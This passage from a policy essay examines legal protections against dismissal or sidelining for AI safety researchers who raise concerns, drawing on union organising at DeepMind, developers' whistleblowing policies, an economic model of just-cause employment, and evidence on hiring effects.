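Staff at Google DeepMind in London are trying this route, mainly because of military contracts. On 12 November 2026 two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot on recognition (Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026)). The company said that it respected employees' right to decide and had acted in good faith. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the union would negotiate for about 1,200 people and that its organisers want a right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds, which is close to a right to withhold a safety judgement.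 However, when the committee imposes recognition on an employer, the union gains bargaining rights only over pay, hours and holidays, so DeepMind could decline to discuss anything else.

Governments could also refuse to buy models from developers without removal protection. Federal law already protects contractors' employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, and Gitau and colleagues cite that provision as a precedent for covering outside evaluators. If the president alone imposed the condition, a later president could revoke it, as President Trump did in January 2025 with President Lyndon Johnson's 1965 order prohibiting discrimination by federal contractors. An agency that urgently wanted a new model would also have little reason to protect the researcher who was delaying it.

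### What developers already promise

OpenAI has already promised its staff much of what the draft rule would require. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) protects staff who raise any good-faith concern that a model could harm customers, other people or society, without requiring a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. It forbids dismissing, demoting or deliberately isolating them for doing so, or reducing their responsibilities. This protection is broader than that of any American whistleblower law that applies to AI developers.

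The policy also excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. A manager who dismissed a researcher for "poor judgement" would say he was managing her performance, and the company would decide whether that was true. Its investigators discuss their findings with departments such as human resources, then agree on the outcome with the appropriate manager. They may contact the employee 30 to 45 days after closing a retaliation case to see whether she has had further trouble.

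OpenAI's compliance team handles safety concerns through a separate process. It asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and can refer the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. The policy says that this is not a formal investigation, and that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) judged OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy the most comprehensive that any leading developer had published. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the policy addressed, at least partly, eight of the group's 13 earlier recommendations. But the policy described no way to appeal. AIWI also warned that company policies create enforceable rights only if they say so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them, and American technology companies'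 contracts usually preserve at-will employment.

Anthropic's published policy is narrower. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and, as AIWI points out, is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. It seems to let outside research partners and evaluators use the reporting channel, though. Anthropic posted an updated version in March 2026, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* page. In January, AIWI found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies. DeepMind's London staff have since complained about legally binding limits on what they can tell the public (Wilkins 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

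So a dismissed researcher can usually enforce these promises only where a statute separately protects what she did. Montana's statute, however, treats a dismissal as wrongful if the employer materially violated an express provision of its own written personnel policy and so denied the employee a fair chance to keep her job. A similar law in California would make OpenAI's existing promise enforceable without a new rule for AI, but it would also give companies a reason to promise less.

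### Trust and secrets

OpenAI defended its dismissals of the three researchers as a matter of trust, and no tribunal can order a developer to trust someone it believes has leaked its secrets. The draft rule would still allow dismissal for a leak. While the case was pending, the company could suspend the accused employee's access to the most sensitive material if it showed the tribunal its evidence within a few days. This weakens interim reinstatement, because an unfounded accusation could keep her away from a release for those few days. The tribunal could then have an approved outside evaluator take over her objection until it ruled, which should not greatly burden a company confident in its evidence.

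### Poor performers and a model of just cause

Some people would use the rule to avoid deserved dismissal. For example, a weak tester who expects a bad review could file a dissent first. The limit on dissents filed after an inquiry has begun would stop the most obvious cases, and records of poor work from before the dissent would help the company in the others. Dismissing an incompetent tester would still take longer, and in the meantime their mistakes could let a dangerous model through or delay a safe one.

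Protection does not necessarily make people work less. *Fire At Will* (Alexander and Holloway 2026) models a government administration and an official over two periods. The official chooses whether to make an effort, which he dislikes but which makes his project more likely to succeed. The administration cannot see his effort directly, but it can pay to monitor him. It knows whether he belongs to its party, and it values loyalty so highly that it would replace any official from the other party if it could. It can always do so under at-will terms, but under just-cause terms it needs evidence of shirking.

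Under at-will terms, an official from the other party makes no effort, because he will lose his job however well he does it. Under just-cause terms, he will work if the burden of effort, as a share of what the job is worth to him, is less than the chance of monitoring times the chance that monitoring catches a shirker. If the administration monitors half the time and monitoring catches two-thirds of shirkers, he will work as long as the burden is less than a third of the job's value to him. For officials of the administration's own party, at-will terms work better, because the administration keeps those whose projects succeed and replaces the others. Just-cause terms therefore become more attractive as the share of officials from the other party rises.

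A safety researcher whose caution annoys leadership is in a similar position to a government official from the opposing party. If the company will dismiss her for objecting, her job gives her no reason to test carefully. A just-cause rule would give her that reason, and would be most useful at developers where safety staff and leadership disagree most.

Several of the model's assumptions fit safety staff badly. It assumes officials care only about keeping their jobs and avoiding effort, which makes at-will terms look worse than they are, because many safety researchers would test carefully out of concern about the result. It also assumes that monitoring never produces false evidence of shirking, which favours just cause. Employers therefore cannot invent a pretext for dismissal, which is the main thing researchers have to fear. In the model, everyone can see whether a project succeeded, but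 a developer may never learn whether a warning was right. Finally, the model concerns effort in government, so it does not show whether protected employees would be more willing to give their employer bad news.

### Hiring fewer dissenters

A developer that cannot easily dismiss a critic may try harder to avoid hiring one. It could ask candidates about their views on slowing AI development, or read what they have posted. A rule about dismissal would not cover hiring decisions, and a rejected candidate would find it even harder than a dismissed employee to prove the motive.

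Research on ordinary employment gives some idea of how much removal protections might discourage hiring. In 2006 David Autor, John Donohue and Stewart Schwab compared American states whose courts had adopted different limits on at-will dismissal. Letting employees enforce an employer's implied promises of job security reduced the share of people in work by roughly 0.8 to 1.7%. Forbidding dismissals that violated public policy had no clear effect. This suggests that a forbidden-motive rule like the draft would discourage hiring less than a general just-cause rule. However, none of those limits was aimed at a small group whom an employer might prefer to do without.

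Outside evaluators partly solve this problem, since a developer does not hire them individually. A regulator could also use the register of safety staff to check whether the team was shrinking while the number of releases grew.

### Losing access without losing the job

The draft forbids sidelining as well as dismissal, but the motive for sidelining is harder to prove because companies often reorganise. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the team's seven employees to other teams and gave the team's leader the new title of chief futurist. Nothing in that account suggests a punishment, but a company that wanted to disperse its critics could make the same announcement.

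Computing power is easier to measure. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, who co-led that work, said when he resigned in May 2024 that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Such a shortage can delay a team's findings as much as losing a researcher, and it may be unrelated to any particular objection from staff.

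The rule could require a developer to record each safety team's staff, model access and computing power, and to explain in writing any large cut made within 90 days of a formal dissent. If a team lost half its computing power a week after objecting to a release, while neighbouring teams lost none, a tribunal would have some evidence of retaliation. The rule would not prohibit a slow decline over two years in which the team filed no dissent because it lacked the resources to find a problem.
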